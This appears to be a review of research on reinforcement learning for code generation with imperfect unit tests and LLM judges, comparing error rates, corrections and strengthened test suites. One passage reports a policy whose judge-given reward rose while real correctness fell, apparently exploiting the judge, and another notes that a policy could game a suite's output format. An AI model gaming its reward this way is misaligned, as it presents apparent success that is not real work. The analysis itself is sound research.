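| FNR | FPR 5% | FPR 15% | FPR 30% | FPR 40% | FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
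| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

Plesner and colleagues warn against using the table to judge which kind of error is worse. An FPR of 50% with an FNR of 5% gives 0.878, and the reverse gives 0.896. But the model learns nothing from a group in which just one of the two errors occurs, whichever it is, so swapping the FPR and FNR leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from a negligible effect of the code-block penalty. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising practitioners to put precision first, but Plesner and colleagues say in the current version that the experiments establish no general preference between precision and recall.

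The sweep gives a rough measure of how much scores vary by chance. The table contains ten pairs of settings that differ only by a swap, and their scores differ by 1.3 points on average and by as much as 2.6. Differences of that size between single runs in this setup are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

In the bottom right corner, J is 0, yet the policy still reached 0.781 at its best, about 70% of the way from 0.487 to the clean peak of 0.900. This is probably because the corruption did not affect the penalty for a missing code block. Plesner and colleagues report that early answers often ran out of space before producing any code, so a policy could gain a great deal just by learning to finish. They cannot separate this improvement from better programming. Some of the tolerance to corruption in their results may therefore come from gains that hardly depend on the tests.

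### What random flips leave out

Random flips isolate the effects of the error rate and of correlation within a group, because the policy cannot learn to trigger them. Both teams also drew new flips every time a problem came up, whereas a real suite with a missing test makes the same mistake each time. Plesner and colleagues state that their experiments do not model such persistent errors. The flip rates were also the same for every problem, but the error rates of real suites vary between problems.

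The supposedly perfect tests also have gaps. MBPP's three tests per exercise determine both the clean reward and the validation score, so an incorrect program that passes them counts as right in both. Rad and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their finite test suite. The example problem in their appendix lists only three tests, the same three samples given in the problem statement.

Plesner and colleagues made the errors more realistic by replacing the tests with a language model judge, which read a program and predicted whether each test would pass. Its mistakes therefore depended on the code. The judge ran at temperature 0, which made its answers nearly repeatable. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.871 and finished at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps and finished at 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept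 rising.

Even with 40% whole-group noise, the average peak was 0.817, well above what training with the small judge achieved, although that judge recognised more than 90% of correct results. The small judge had lower precision than the larger one, but each judge was used in only one run and graded a different policy's programs. Precision falls when a policy gets worse, so the small judge's low precision may be partly a result of the bad training as well as a cause of it. Rising reward with falling correctness fits a policy that exploits its judge, but Plesner and colleagues did not identify a particular exploit.

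### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows its suite's error rates, it can try to undo their effect on the reward. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, adapt a method from supervised learning with noisy labels. They replace each reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, J is 0.7, so an accepted program gets a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one gets about −0.14. On average, a correct program then gets 1 (0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14) and an incorrect one gets 0, as with a perfect suite.

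In ordinary GRPO the correction has no effect, because normalising the rewards cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would have been without noise. They ran most of their experiments with Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. When all problems share one pair of rates, as in their experiments, this is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1/J and the KL penalty by J. It can undo the lower endpoint that a KL penalty causes under noise, but it enlarges the random part of each update as much as the useful part.

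El Mansouri and colleagues tested artificially flipped rewards on grade-school mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-1B scored 65.7% with clean rewards, 59.8% with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, and 71.0% with the same noise and their correction. Restoring the signal lost to noise cannot explain a score above the clean one. They suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but the larger effective learning rate could have the same effect.

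Their experiment on code used a learned reward model instead of test suites to judge solutions to programming problems from the APPS collection. The model wrongly accepted 53% of incorrect solutions and rejected 23% of correct ones. The correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 9.0% to 10.5% and Llama-3.2-1B from 8.55% to 8.68%. These gains are small next to the variation in their other results. In one mathematics comparison, applying the correction to ordinary GRPO without adjusting the standard deviation lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8%. By their argument, the two methods give identical advantages, so the 3.7-point gap must come from chance or implementation details.

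Estimating the rates also requires labelled programs. About 1,100 correct and 1,100 incorrect programs are enough to estimate J to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence when J is 0.9, according to El Mansouri and colleagues' bound. When J is 0.3, the bound rises to about 9,700 of each. The researchers made their incorrect programs by adding bugs to correct ones, and a test suite may catch these bugs more or less often than it catches a policy's own mistakes.

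Gupta and Joshi describe an alternative correction from Cai and colleagues that needs only the false negative rate. A small second verifier estimates this rate during training by rechecking about 10% of rejected answers. In mathematics, when the checker wrongly rejected certain answer formats, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. Zhu and Kang found that the correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes. None of these experiments applied a correction to rewards from unit tests.

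## First comparisons of weak and strengthened tests on the same problems

From 2025 on, several teams compared real test suites instead of flipping results at random. They wrote new tests for existing contest problems, then trained the same model once with the old tests and once with the new ones. Training with the new tests gave higher accuracy each time, usually by one or two points.

### Writing stronger tests

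The old tests came mainly from two datasets. Most tests in CodeContests came from mutation, which makes random changes to existing inputs. In TACO, a collection of about 26,000 problems, a language model wrote the inputs directly, which kept them small because no model can write out a graph with a million vertices. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues also found that 39.7% of TACO problems have five or fewer tests.

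For the strengthened suites, a language model writes programs that generate inputs. He and colleagues used GPT-4o to build HardTests, which has four kinds of input:

- LLMGen inputs are small ones that the model writes itself, imitating the samples in the problem statement.
- RPGen inputs come from a function that returns a random valid input on each call.
- SPGen inputs replace RPGen inputs where some answers are rare. If random inputs to a yes/no problem nearly always give "Yes", a program that always prints "Yes" could pass them all. The model therefore writes a separate function for each kind of answer.
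- HackGen inputs target particular mistakes. The model first lists several ways someone might try to solve the problem, then writes functions meant to make those attempts fail.

Like the chain-shaped tree, HackGen inputs can expose slow programs that random tests miss. One AtCoder problem gives the heights of a row of squares and asks for the longest walk to the right that never goes uphill. A model wrote a program that tried every starting square. It passed the random tests, because walks over random heights end after a step or two, but it timed out on steadily falling heights.

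A validator program, also written by GPT-4o, discards inputs that break the problem's constraints. The pipeline gets the outputs by running up to eight human solutions from contest sites. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, it keeps the inputs on which they agree. About a quarter of the problems accept more than one output, and for these GPT-4o writes a judging function. The dataset covers 26,600 problems, with an average of 39 tests each. Generating the tests cost about $0.23 per problem.

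Wang and colleagues used two agents to produce test inputs for CodeContests+. The generator agent writes a generator program and about 20 commands for producing inputs of different sizes and shapes. The validator agent writes a program that checks each input and reports which constraint it breaks, so that the generator agent can revise its code. The validator program must accept the sample inputs from the problem statement. This check catches validators that are too strict but not those that overlook a constraint, and Wang and colleagues found no automatic way to catch the latter.

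In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept an input only if two known solutions gave the same output within the time and memory limits, instead of checking it with a validator program. Ye and colleagues kept the validator but cut each finished suite to about a fifth of its size, or roughly 20 tests. They chose tests that exposed errors in wrong programs written by models of several sizes, which they used to imitate programmers of different skill.

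### How the suites sort programs

He et al. compared suites on 1,253 problems from AtCoder and Codeforces, using ten programs per problem from each of three models. The table shows their results for the weakest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The last two columns, calculated from precision and recall, give the number of wrong programs accepted for every 100 correct programs the model wrote. Both suites judged the same programs, so the suite with the lower number is stricter.

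| Difficulty | Precision, TACO | Precision, HardTests | Recall, TACO | Recall, HardTests | Wrong accepted per 100 right, TACO | Wrong accepted per 100 right, HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 95.2% | 79.5% | 98.0% | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 76.0% | 95.0% | 80.9% | 98.3% | 26 | 5 |
| 3 | 53.8% | 70.8% | 65.5% | 75.4% | 56 | 31 |
| 4 and above | 17.8% | 55.9% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 415 | 75 |
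| Average | 61.0% | 79.2% | 79.0% | 91.7% | – | – |

On the easiest problems, TACO is slightly stricter than HardTests, and HardTests is better only because it accepts more correct programs. On the hardest problems, TACO accepts about four wrong programs for every correct one written, while HardTests accepts fewer than one. The round recall figures for the hardest problems suggest that the model wrote few correct programs, so these results are imprecise. The CodeContests tests had lower average precision (51.6%) but higher recall (86.0%) than TACO's.

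The comparison depends on the source of the programs. The precision gap between HardTests and TACO shrinks from 18 points for the 7B model to 11 for a 14B model and 5 for GPT-4o, while the recall gap grows from 13 points to 16 to 21. On programs written by people, TACO has higher precision (81.5% against 79.1%) and accepts fewer wrong programs at every difficulty level. He and colleagues attribute the pattern to slow programs, which HardTests is good at catching and which are about half as common among people's wrong answers (14.9%) as among the models'.

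Many of TACO's false negatives come from missing judging functions. One problem asks for the quotient of two numbers to within 0.001. A correct program printed ten decimal places, and TACO rejected it because the text differed from the stored answer. This error is systematic, so a policy could learn to print its answers the way TACO stores them.

The labelling may have inflated every suite's error rate. According to the first version of the paper, the team submitted half the programs to Codeforces for problems on which the suites disagreed, but only 5% for problems on which they agreed, and then pooled the verdicts. Unless the team reweighted the results, the problems with disagreements would count about ten times too heavily relative to the others.

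Wang and colleagues tested CodeContests+ on 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts. They counted the problems whose test suites accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones. With 98 tests per problem, CodeContests+ had almost twice as many such problems as CodeContests, which has 101. With only 25, it still had over 80% more. Validity therefore explains much more of the improvement than the number of tests, which explains little, since so many of the old suites contained invalid tests or lacked a necessary checker.

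For Klear-CodeTest, Fu and colleagues report a TPR of 91.4% and a TNR of 87.8%, compared with 89.1% and 84.3% for the generated tests in CodeContests. These rates are hard to interpret because a program was labelled correct only if it passed every test from both sources. Every correct program therefore passes both suites, and both TPRs should be 100% unless programs behaved differently from run to run. The labels also depended partly on Klear-CodeTest's own tests, so any correct program that those tests wrongly rejected would count as an incorrect program rightly rejected.

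Ye and colleagues measured only strictness. Their best suite detected 95.6% of incorrect programs, compared with 89.3% for TACO's original tests. They do not report how many correct programs either suite rejects.

### Accuracy after training

He et al. trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO twice on about 5,000 problems found in both TACO and HardTests, changing only the tests between runs. Both runs used groups of 32 programs and no KL penalty, and rewarded a program only if it passed every test. They took the checkpoint with the best validation reward from the first 100 steps of each run and evaluated it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

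| Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Trained with TACO tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

Training with HardTests raised pass@10 far more than pass@1. The model solved more of the problems at least once in ten attempts, but solved those problems less reliably.

The other teams also used LiveCodeBench. Fu and colleagues trained the same model in its thinking mode with DAPO and compared results after 65 steps. Ye and colleagues trained four 7B models on TACO problems with GRPO, in groups of only four programs. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

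| New tests | Model | Before training | Old tests | New tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-CodeTest | Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 57.3 | 59.1 | +1.8 |
| Themis | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9 | 17.9 | 18.6 | +0.7 |
| Themis | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.6 | 18.6 | 19.8 | +1.2 |
| Themis | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.9 | 18.7 | 19.3 | +0.6 |
| Themis | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 15.9 | 18.7 | 20.1 | +1.4 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. Training with the old TACO tests raised the four 7B models by 2.8 to 8.0 points, and the new tests added another 0.6 to 1.4 points. With the new tests, Qwen2.5-7B's scores on three benchmarks average 53.9, which is 1.2 points above its average of 52.7 with the old ones. *Themis* gives this average as 56.7, which would make the gain 4.0 points, but that does not match the individual benchmark scores.

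Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on examples of reasoning and then trained it with DAPO. They sampled 15 answers per problem. Accuracy was higher with CodeContests+ than with CodeContests at every difficulty: 96.5% against 95.8% on easy problems, 81.2% against 78.6% on medium ones and 34.0% against 32.9% on hard ones. The next table compares these gains with those of the other two teams that reported results by difficulty.

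| Gain from new tests, in points | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+, 32B model | +0.7 | +2.6 | +1.1 |
| Klear-CodeTest, 4B model | +0.1 | +2.6 | +1.5 |
| Themis, mean of four 7B models | −0.2 | +2.3 | +0.6 |

All three teams found the largest gain on medium problems. The 32B and 4B models already solved over 95% of the easy problems, so they had little room to improve. The 7B models solved fewer than 60% of the easy problems and still gained nothing on them, perhaps because TACO's tests for easy problems were already strict. The models probably gained less on hard problems because they rarely solved them, which left few groups with both passing and failing solutions to learn from.

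The benefit may be larger when the old tests are very weak. Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 random problems from KodCode, a dataset in which language models wrote the problems, solutions and tests. Rewards soon approached 1, so most groups gave no training signal, and the model improved only from 15.9% to 16.4%. Removing easy problems and problems with few tests raised the result to 17.5%, and adding tests from Themis raised it to 19.4%. Ye and colleagues attribute the small gain in the first run to false positives. But easy problems also push rewards towards 1, and the filter removed both easy and thinly tested problems, so its effect could come from either change.

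He and colleagues also tried rejection sampling, a simpler use of tests that fine-tunes a model on its own accepted answers. They sampled five answers per problem from Qwen3-4B and kept 4,989 problems with at least one accepted and one rejected answer. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model, each on one answer per problem.

| Answers used for fine-tuning | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
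| None | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Rejected by HardTests | 34.00% | 54.92% |
| Chosen at random | 32.75% | 57.14% |
| Accepted by HardTests | 36.00% | 60.00% |

Training on accepted answers lowered pass@1 the least and raised pass@10. Random answers led to a lower pass@1 than rejected ones, even though some of the random answers were right, so differences of a point or so are probably noise. The experiment shows that HardTests' verdicts are informative, but it used only one suite, so it cannot show that a stricter suite would help more.

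### How much could be chance

Each of the 105 problems counts for almost a full percentage point. He and colleagues do not report how many training seeds they used or how many answers they sampled per problem. Their scores suggest ten answers per problem, because the pass@10 values in the reinforcement learning experiment correspond to 59, 60 and 68 solved problems, and the pass@1 values match 404, 388 and 414 correct answers out of 1,050 almost exactly.

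If so, the two trained models differ by only 26 answers at pass@1. On a new set of 105 similar problems, each model's score would have a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points. Testing both models on the same problems cancels some of this error, but how much depends on per-problem results, which the team does not report. Even on the same problems, sampling new answers would give the 2.5-point gap a standard error of up to about 1.7 points. A second training run could also produce different scores.

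He et al. conclude that TACO's tests hurt the model. Their evidence is that the model gave 16 fewer correct answers out of 1,050 after training than before, a difference well within the noise. The pass@10 result is stronger, with 68 problems solved after training on HardTests and 60 after training on TACO. This gap would be significant at the 5% level in a sign test only if the HardTests model failed at most two of the problems the TACO model solved.

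The validation curves add little evidence. The HardTests curve is generally higher than the TACO curve, which He and colleagues take as a sign of better rewards, but they do not say which tests produced the scores. If each run was scored on its own tests, and TACO's tests rejected more correct programs, the HardTests curve could be higher even if the two policies were equally good.

The other comparisons leave similar doubts. Wang and colleagues use 15 answers per problem, which reduces sampling noise, but none of the three groups (Wang, Fu and Ye and their colleagues) reports the spread across training runs. Most of the gains are about as large as the average gap of 1.3 points between Plesner and colleagues' equivalent runs.

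The consistency of the results is better evidence than any single gap. The teams made seven main comparisons, counting each of the four 7B models separately, and all seven favour the new tests. If the tests made no difference and the comparisons were independent, all seven would do so 1 time in 128. But the comparisons are not fully independent, because the four 7B models belong to one family and share their training data. Each team was also presenting its own tests, so it had less reason to publish an unfavourable comparison.

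### Whether the problems were the same

The runs on TACO and HardTests used the same problems, but it is unclear whether the two runs in the CodeContests+ comparison did. When describing their data cleaning, Wang and colleagues state that both runs used identical problems. Later they write that they trained on "CodeContests+HQ", a subset on which the new tests have true positive and true negative rates of at least 90%, and on "the original CodeContests". Both statements can be true only if the run with the old tests also used the problems in that subset. Otherwise, the gain could come partly from the different problems and not only from the better tests.

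If the run with old tests did include the full set, the policy would have learned little from many of the problems, because about 40% of the old suites that Wang and colleagues measured rejected at least 90% of correct programs. With DAPO's resampling, these problems would mostly waste computation and reduce the variety of the training data. Some of the gain could then come from having more usable problems.

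Fu and colleagues chose the problems separately for each run. They sampled answers from Qwen3-4B, removed the problems on which no answer passed, and kept 3,000 problems for each suite. This removed the most obviously invalid suites from the run with old tests, so problems that no program could pass are less likely to explain the 1.8-point gain. But the two sets of 3,000 problems may differ, and one may have been better training material.

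Each of these runs also used only 16 randomly chosen tests per problem, although Klear-CodeTest averages 86. He et al. found that removing 60% of the tests in HardTests lowered its precision by about 6%, so the suites Fu et al. used in training were probably less strict than the full suites they measured.

Ye and colleagues trained on 10,000 problems with each test suite, but they do not say whether the two sets contain the same problems. Their pipeline failed to produce tests for about 8% of problems even with its best model.

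### Strictness and validity changed together

Even a perfectly matched comparison would not show why the new tests helped, because HardTests both rejects more of the incorrect programs that models write and accepts more of the correct ones than TACO does. For the 7B model's programs, average recall (the share of correct programs accepted) was about 92% with HardTests and 79% with TACO. He et al. interpret higher precision as a sign of harder tests, but precision also rises when a suite stops rejecting correct programs.

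The mean-field formula for GRPO gives a rough idea of how much each change could contribute. The table applies it to the 7B model's results at difficulty 2, assuming very large groups and random errors. The formula requires the share of correct programs, which He and colleagues do not report, so the table uses two assumed values. The middle rows describe hypothetical suites that combine the recall of one suite with the strictness of the other. Each figure is a calculated learning speed, given as a share of the speed with a perfect suite.

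| Suite | 20% of programs right | 50% of programs right |
|---|---|---|
| TACO | 73% | 55% |
| TACO's strictness, HardTests' recall | 85% | 75% |
| TACO's recall, HardTests' strictness | 84% | 76% |
| HardTests | 96% | 93% |

At this difficulty, better validity and greater strictness contribute almost equally to the advantage. At difficulty 1, all of the advantage would come from validity, because TACO is the stricter suite there. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, but it was not among the models whose programs they graded. If it resembles the stronger models in that group, for which the recall gap was larger and the precision gap smaller, validity would matter more.

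The other suites have the same problem. Wang and colleagues single out TPR as the main improvement in CodeContests+. Klear-CodeTest has both a higher TPR and a higher TNR than the old tests. Themis filters out invalid inputs while adding stricter ones, so it may have improved validity too, but nobody measured by how much.

The test harness can also change how many correct programs pass. Fu and colleagues ran recorded solutions to 8,234 CodeContests problems on the public tests in two sandboxes. In Firejail, a common choice, 6,851 passed, and in the team's own sandbox, 7,058 passed. The programs and tests were the same, so the difference came from the harness. It did not affect their training comparison, because both runs used Firejail.

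He and colleagues had already built the suites needed to separate strictness from validity. To measure what each kind of input adds, they graded the 7B model's programs with parts of HardTests:

| Tests used | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| LLMGen only | 42.4% | 92.3% |
| LLMGen with RPGen or SPGen | 64.7% | 92.0% |
| All of HardTests | 79.2% | 91.7% |

Precision nearly doubles from the first row to the last, while recall changes by less than one point. Training separately with each of the three would therefore vary strictness and leave validity almost unchanged. LLMGen alone has lower precision but higher recall than TACO, so training separately with each of those would compare a more valid suite with a stricter one. He et al. report training only with TACO and the full HardTests.

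They also measured a second suitable pair of test suites, for problems without a known solution. On 165 AtCoder problems, their tests had an FPR of 17.7% and an FNR of 2.2%, compared with 32.5% and 2.6% for tests made by the method of an earlier project, AceCoder. The two suites differ greatly in strictness and very little in validity, but He and colleagues report no training on either. Later projects, including *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), built more strengthened suites, which made it possible to compare several with one another.

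## Comparisons among several strengthened suites

In 2026 several teams each trained one model on more than one strengthened suite. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares five suites, including its own, RobustTests. Cai and colleagues compare CodeContests-O with HardTests, the original CodeContests and three sizes of CodeContests+. *CodeHacker* compares CodeContests+ with CodeContests++, a hardened version of it. All three comparisons include CodeContests+ and measure accuracy on LiveCodeBench, so CodeContests+ can serve as a common baseline.

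| | RobustTests | CodeContests-O | CodeContests++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned first | Qwen3-4B |
| Algorithm and group size | GRPO, 8 | GRPO, 4 | DAPO, 8 |
| Training problems | about 3,300 | 11,682 in the dataset | not reported |
| Tests per problem | about 40 | about 40 | not reported |
| Accuracy with CodeContests+ | 65.4% | 26.5% to 29.6% | 43.9% |
| Accuracy with the new suite | 68.4% | 34.6% | 46.7% |
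| Gain in points | 3.0 | 5.0 to 8.1 | 2.8 |

None of the teams reports repeated training runs, and each found that its own suite worked best.

### Tests aimed at nearly right programs

To build RobustTests, Zhang and colleagues first had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs with subtle bugs, such as an integer overflow or a missed boundary case. They kept the programs that passed some of the existing tests but not all, and only one program for each pattern of passes and failures. The model then saw these programs next to a reference solution and wrote tests that the reference should pass and at least one faulty program should fail. The new tests joined the existing CodeContests+ tests in one pool, which went through three filters:

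- A validator program removed inputs that broke the problem's constraints.
- The reference solution recomputed every output, and the team dropped tests that every faulty program passed.
- A clustering algorithm grouped tests that failed similar sets of faulty programs. The final suite took tests from each cluster in turn until it had about 40.

One contest problem asks for the length of every edge in a tree, given the sum of each node's distances to all the others. It had 177 existing tests, and the model wrote 75 more, guided by 12 faulty programs. The validator removed two of these 252 tests, and two others were dropped because they exposed no faulty program. The clustering step chose 40 of the remaining 248.

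All five suites in the training comparison had about 40 tests per problem. In the "naive" suite, a language model wrote the tests directly. Only RobustTests used a reward with partial credit in the main comparison, so the table also includes a run of RobustTests with an all-or-nothing reward.

| Suite | Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | plain | 65.75 | 35.41 |
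| HardTests, reimplemented | plain | 65.25 | 35.65 |
| CodeContests+ | plain | 65.41 | 35.56 |
| CodeContests-O | plain | 66.21 | 36.43 |
| RobustTests | plain | 67.84 | 38.47 |
| RobustTests | partial credit | 68.39 | 38.50 |

Zhang and colleagues report an advantage of about 3 points on LiveCodeBench. With the same plain reward, the advantage is 2.4 points over CodeContests+ and 1.6 over CodeContests-O. They give no score for the untrained model, so it is unclear how large these differences are relative to the total gain from training.

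With neither the clustering step nor the new tests, the score was 65.41, the same as for CodeContests+, again using 40 tests per problem and the plain reward. Clustering alone raised it by 1.5 points to 66.91, the new tests alone by 1.4 points to 66.82, and the two together by 2.4 points. The gain from clustering is more surprising, because it required only a better choice among the tests that CodeContests+ already had. When running tests takes a lot of compute, choosing them well may help as much as writing more.

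Zhang and colleagues attribute these gains to fewer false positives. They show that fewer of Qwen3-32B's programs pass the full RobustTests suites than pass versions that omit one of the steps. But fewer programs would also pass if the full suites had more false negatives, and they report no TPR or TNR for any suite.

### What invalid tests cost

Removing the validator, which checks the inputs of the generated tests, lowered the score with the plain reward from 67.84 to 66.02. This loss of 1.8 points is three quarters of the advantage over CodeContests+.

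In an audit of the pipeline, the validator rejected about 30% of the roughly 200 raw tests per problem as invalid. The reference solution had run on all of them without failing, so running a known solution would not have exposed the bad inputs. The filter based on faulty programs doesn't help either, because an input that breaks the constraints can make many programs fail and therefore look like a good test.

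Zhang and colleagues inspected the accepted tests by hand and found that about 10% were still invalid. One of these, for the tree problem above, uses a chain of eight nodes and gives distance sums of 32 and 28 for the first two. Moving from node 1 to node 2 brings seven nodes closer and takes one further away, so the sum should fall by six times the length of the edge between them. It falls by 4, which would make the edge two thirds of a unit long, but the problem guarantees whole-number lengths of at least 1. The validator had checked that the graph was a tree and that the numbers were in range, but not whether any valid edge lengths could produce those sums. The stored answer for this edge is 0, and the test rejected correct programs written by Qwen3-32B.

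If invalid tests were spread evenly across problems, with each test having a 10% chance of being invalid, only 1.5% of suites with 40 tests would be free of them. If each invalid test also rejected every correct program, the plain reward would have been zero on almost every problem and training would have failed. Training didn't fail, so either the invalid tests are concentrated in a minority of problems, or most correct programs give the same output as the reference solution even on inputs that violate the problem's constraints. The 1.8-point loss from false negatives is therefore specific to this pipeline, and the same share of invalid tests could cause a much larger or smaller loss elsewhere.

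### Partial credit

Even a careful validator misses some invalid tests, so Zhang and colleagues also changed the reward. A program receives 1.1 if it passes every test and −0.1 if it passes none. Otherwise it receives one tenth of the share it passes, so passing 30 tests out of 40 gives 0.075. The paper's formula appears to contain a misprint. It gives 1.1 when the number of passed tests is 1, so a program would receive 1.1 for passing a single test and 0.1 for passing all 40. The condition must be that the share of passed tests is 1.

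| Tests used in training | Plain reward | Partial credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustTests | 67.84 | 68.39 | +0.55 |
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 | 66.30 | +0.89 |
| RobustTests without the validator | 66.02 | 67.21 | +1.19 |

Partial credit helped most when the invalid tests were left in, recovering about two thirds of the loss. It can do this because of how GRPO scales rewards. Suppose one invalid test out of 40 rejects every correct program, and a group of 8 contains four correct programs, which pass 39 tests, and four wrong ones, which pass 30. Under the plain reward, all eight get zero and the group contributes nothing to training. With partial credit, the correct programs get 0.0975 and the wrong ones get 0.075, so their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as with a perfect suite.

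The same arithmetic can also do harm. If all eight programs are wrong, and one passes 36 tests while the others pass 20, the best one gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as GRPO would give the only correct program in a group of eight. Under the plain reward, the group would have had no effect. The factor of one tenth does not reduce this advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The factor matters only when the group also contains a program that passes every test or none, because those two rewards are fixed. If one program earns 1.1, the differences between the failures become negligible. This may be why results hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues varied the factor between 0.05 and 0.20, although setting it to zero clearly lowered them.

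In a more thorough study of partial credit, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found no lasting benefit. They used the share of tests passed as the whole reward. They ran both GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They trained on 3,521 problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench for 768 steps, with 16 programs per group, and evaluated on 403 other problems.

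| Model and algorithm | pass@1, plain | pass@1, share passed | pass@16, plain | pass@16, share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the first of these settings, partial credit made learning faster early on, but the plain reward caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO, which is consistent with the lead coming from GRPO magnifying small differences between failures. Giving harder tests more weight, or switching to the plain reward a third of the way through training, did not reliably beat the plain reward either.

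To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems for which no program in the group passed every test, and made one small update with partial credit. On average, the update barely changed the probability of a known correct solution. A language model then sorted the failed programs into those that needed only small repairs and those with the wrong approach. In 57% of the groups, at least one program with the wrong approach had a positive advantage while a repairable one had a negative advantage. For example, one problem was to compute, for each entry in a grid, the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. A program that multiplied everything into one enormous number and then divided passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, and scored higher than a program with a better method and a small mistake.

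The two studies differ in the scale of the partial credit, the models and the tests. Li and colleagues' problems probably had fewer invalid tests than a suite generated by a language model. If so, the results are compatible, because partial credit can make up for false negatives but adds little when there are few of them.

### Feedback from known solutions

Zhang and colleagues wrote tests against faulty programs from a language model, while Cai and colleagues used real submissions, both right and wrong. In the latter work, GPT-5 wrote a program to generate test inputs, a list of commands to run it with, and a checker for problems with several valid answers. Cai and colleagues ran the resulting tests on the known solutions and showed GPT-5 which correct solutions had failed and which wrong ones had passed. GPT-5 then edited the generator and the commands. The process stopped once the suite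 reached a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 90%, or after three rounds.

Before any feedback, the suites had an average TPR of 86.0% and an average TNR of 89.4%. The first round mainly reduced false negatives, raising the TPR to 89.2% and the TNR only to 89.6%. The next two rounds mainly made the suites stricter, bringing the TPR to 89.4% and the TNR to 90.9%. These figures somewhat overstate the quality of the final suites, because the rates were measured on the same solutions that supplied the feedback.

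For the training comparison, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to Codeforces problems and then ran GRPO with each dataset.

| Suite | Tests per problem | TPR | TNR | pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | – | 25.05% |
| CodeContests | 96 | 85.18% | 81.52% | 27.10% |
| CodeContests+, small | 25 | 85.68% | 86.03% | 26.52% |
| CodeContests+, medium | 62 | 85.05% | 88.82% | 29.17% |
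| CodeContests+, large | 97 | 83.84% | 89.35% | 29.61% |
| HardTests | not given | 68.06% | 89.17% | 26.54% |
| CodeContests-O | 40 | 89.37% | 90.89% | 34.57% |

The paper's headline improvement of 9.52 points is measured against the starting model. The lead over the best rival suite is 5.0 points.

The three sizes of CodeContests+ share the same problems and the same method of generating tests, so comparing them comes close to testing the effect of strictness alone. Going from 25 tests to 97 raised the TNR by 3.3 points and lowered the TPR by 1.8 points. Accuracy after training rose by 3.1 points, so the benefit of stricter tests outweighed the harm from more false negatives. However, training on the original CodeContests produced a slightly better model than training on the small version of CodeContests+, even though the original has a worse TPR and TNR. Differences of half a point in this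 table probably mean little.

HardTests had about the same TNR as the large version of CodeContests+ but rejected almost a third of the correct solutions, and training with it gave a score 3.1 points lower. This is good evidence that false negatives harm training only if the measured TPR is reliable. After removing invalid inputs and using improved checkers, *CodeHacker* reports a TPR for HardTests of 98.3% on problems with a single valid output and 86.6% on problems that need a checker. It also reports a much lower TNR, at 79.3% and 75.4% respectively. The two evaluations used different problems, but the gap suggests that a suite's measured error rates can depend heavily on the checkers and the test harness.

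The average error rates don't explain why CodeContests-O did so well. For a policy that is right a quarter of the time, the mean-field formula predicts only about 9% faster learning with CodeContests-O than with the large version of CodeContests+. Yet the gain over the starting model was about twice as large, 9.5 points against 4.6. Chance may account for some of the difference. Another possible reason is that the averages don't show how bad the worst suites are. Feedback improves test suites most when they reject nearly every correct solution, and repairing such a suite makes a useless problem usable.

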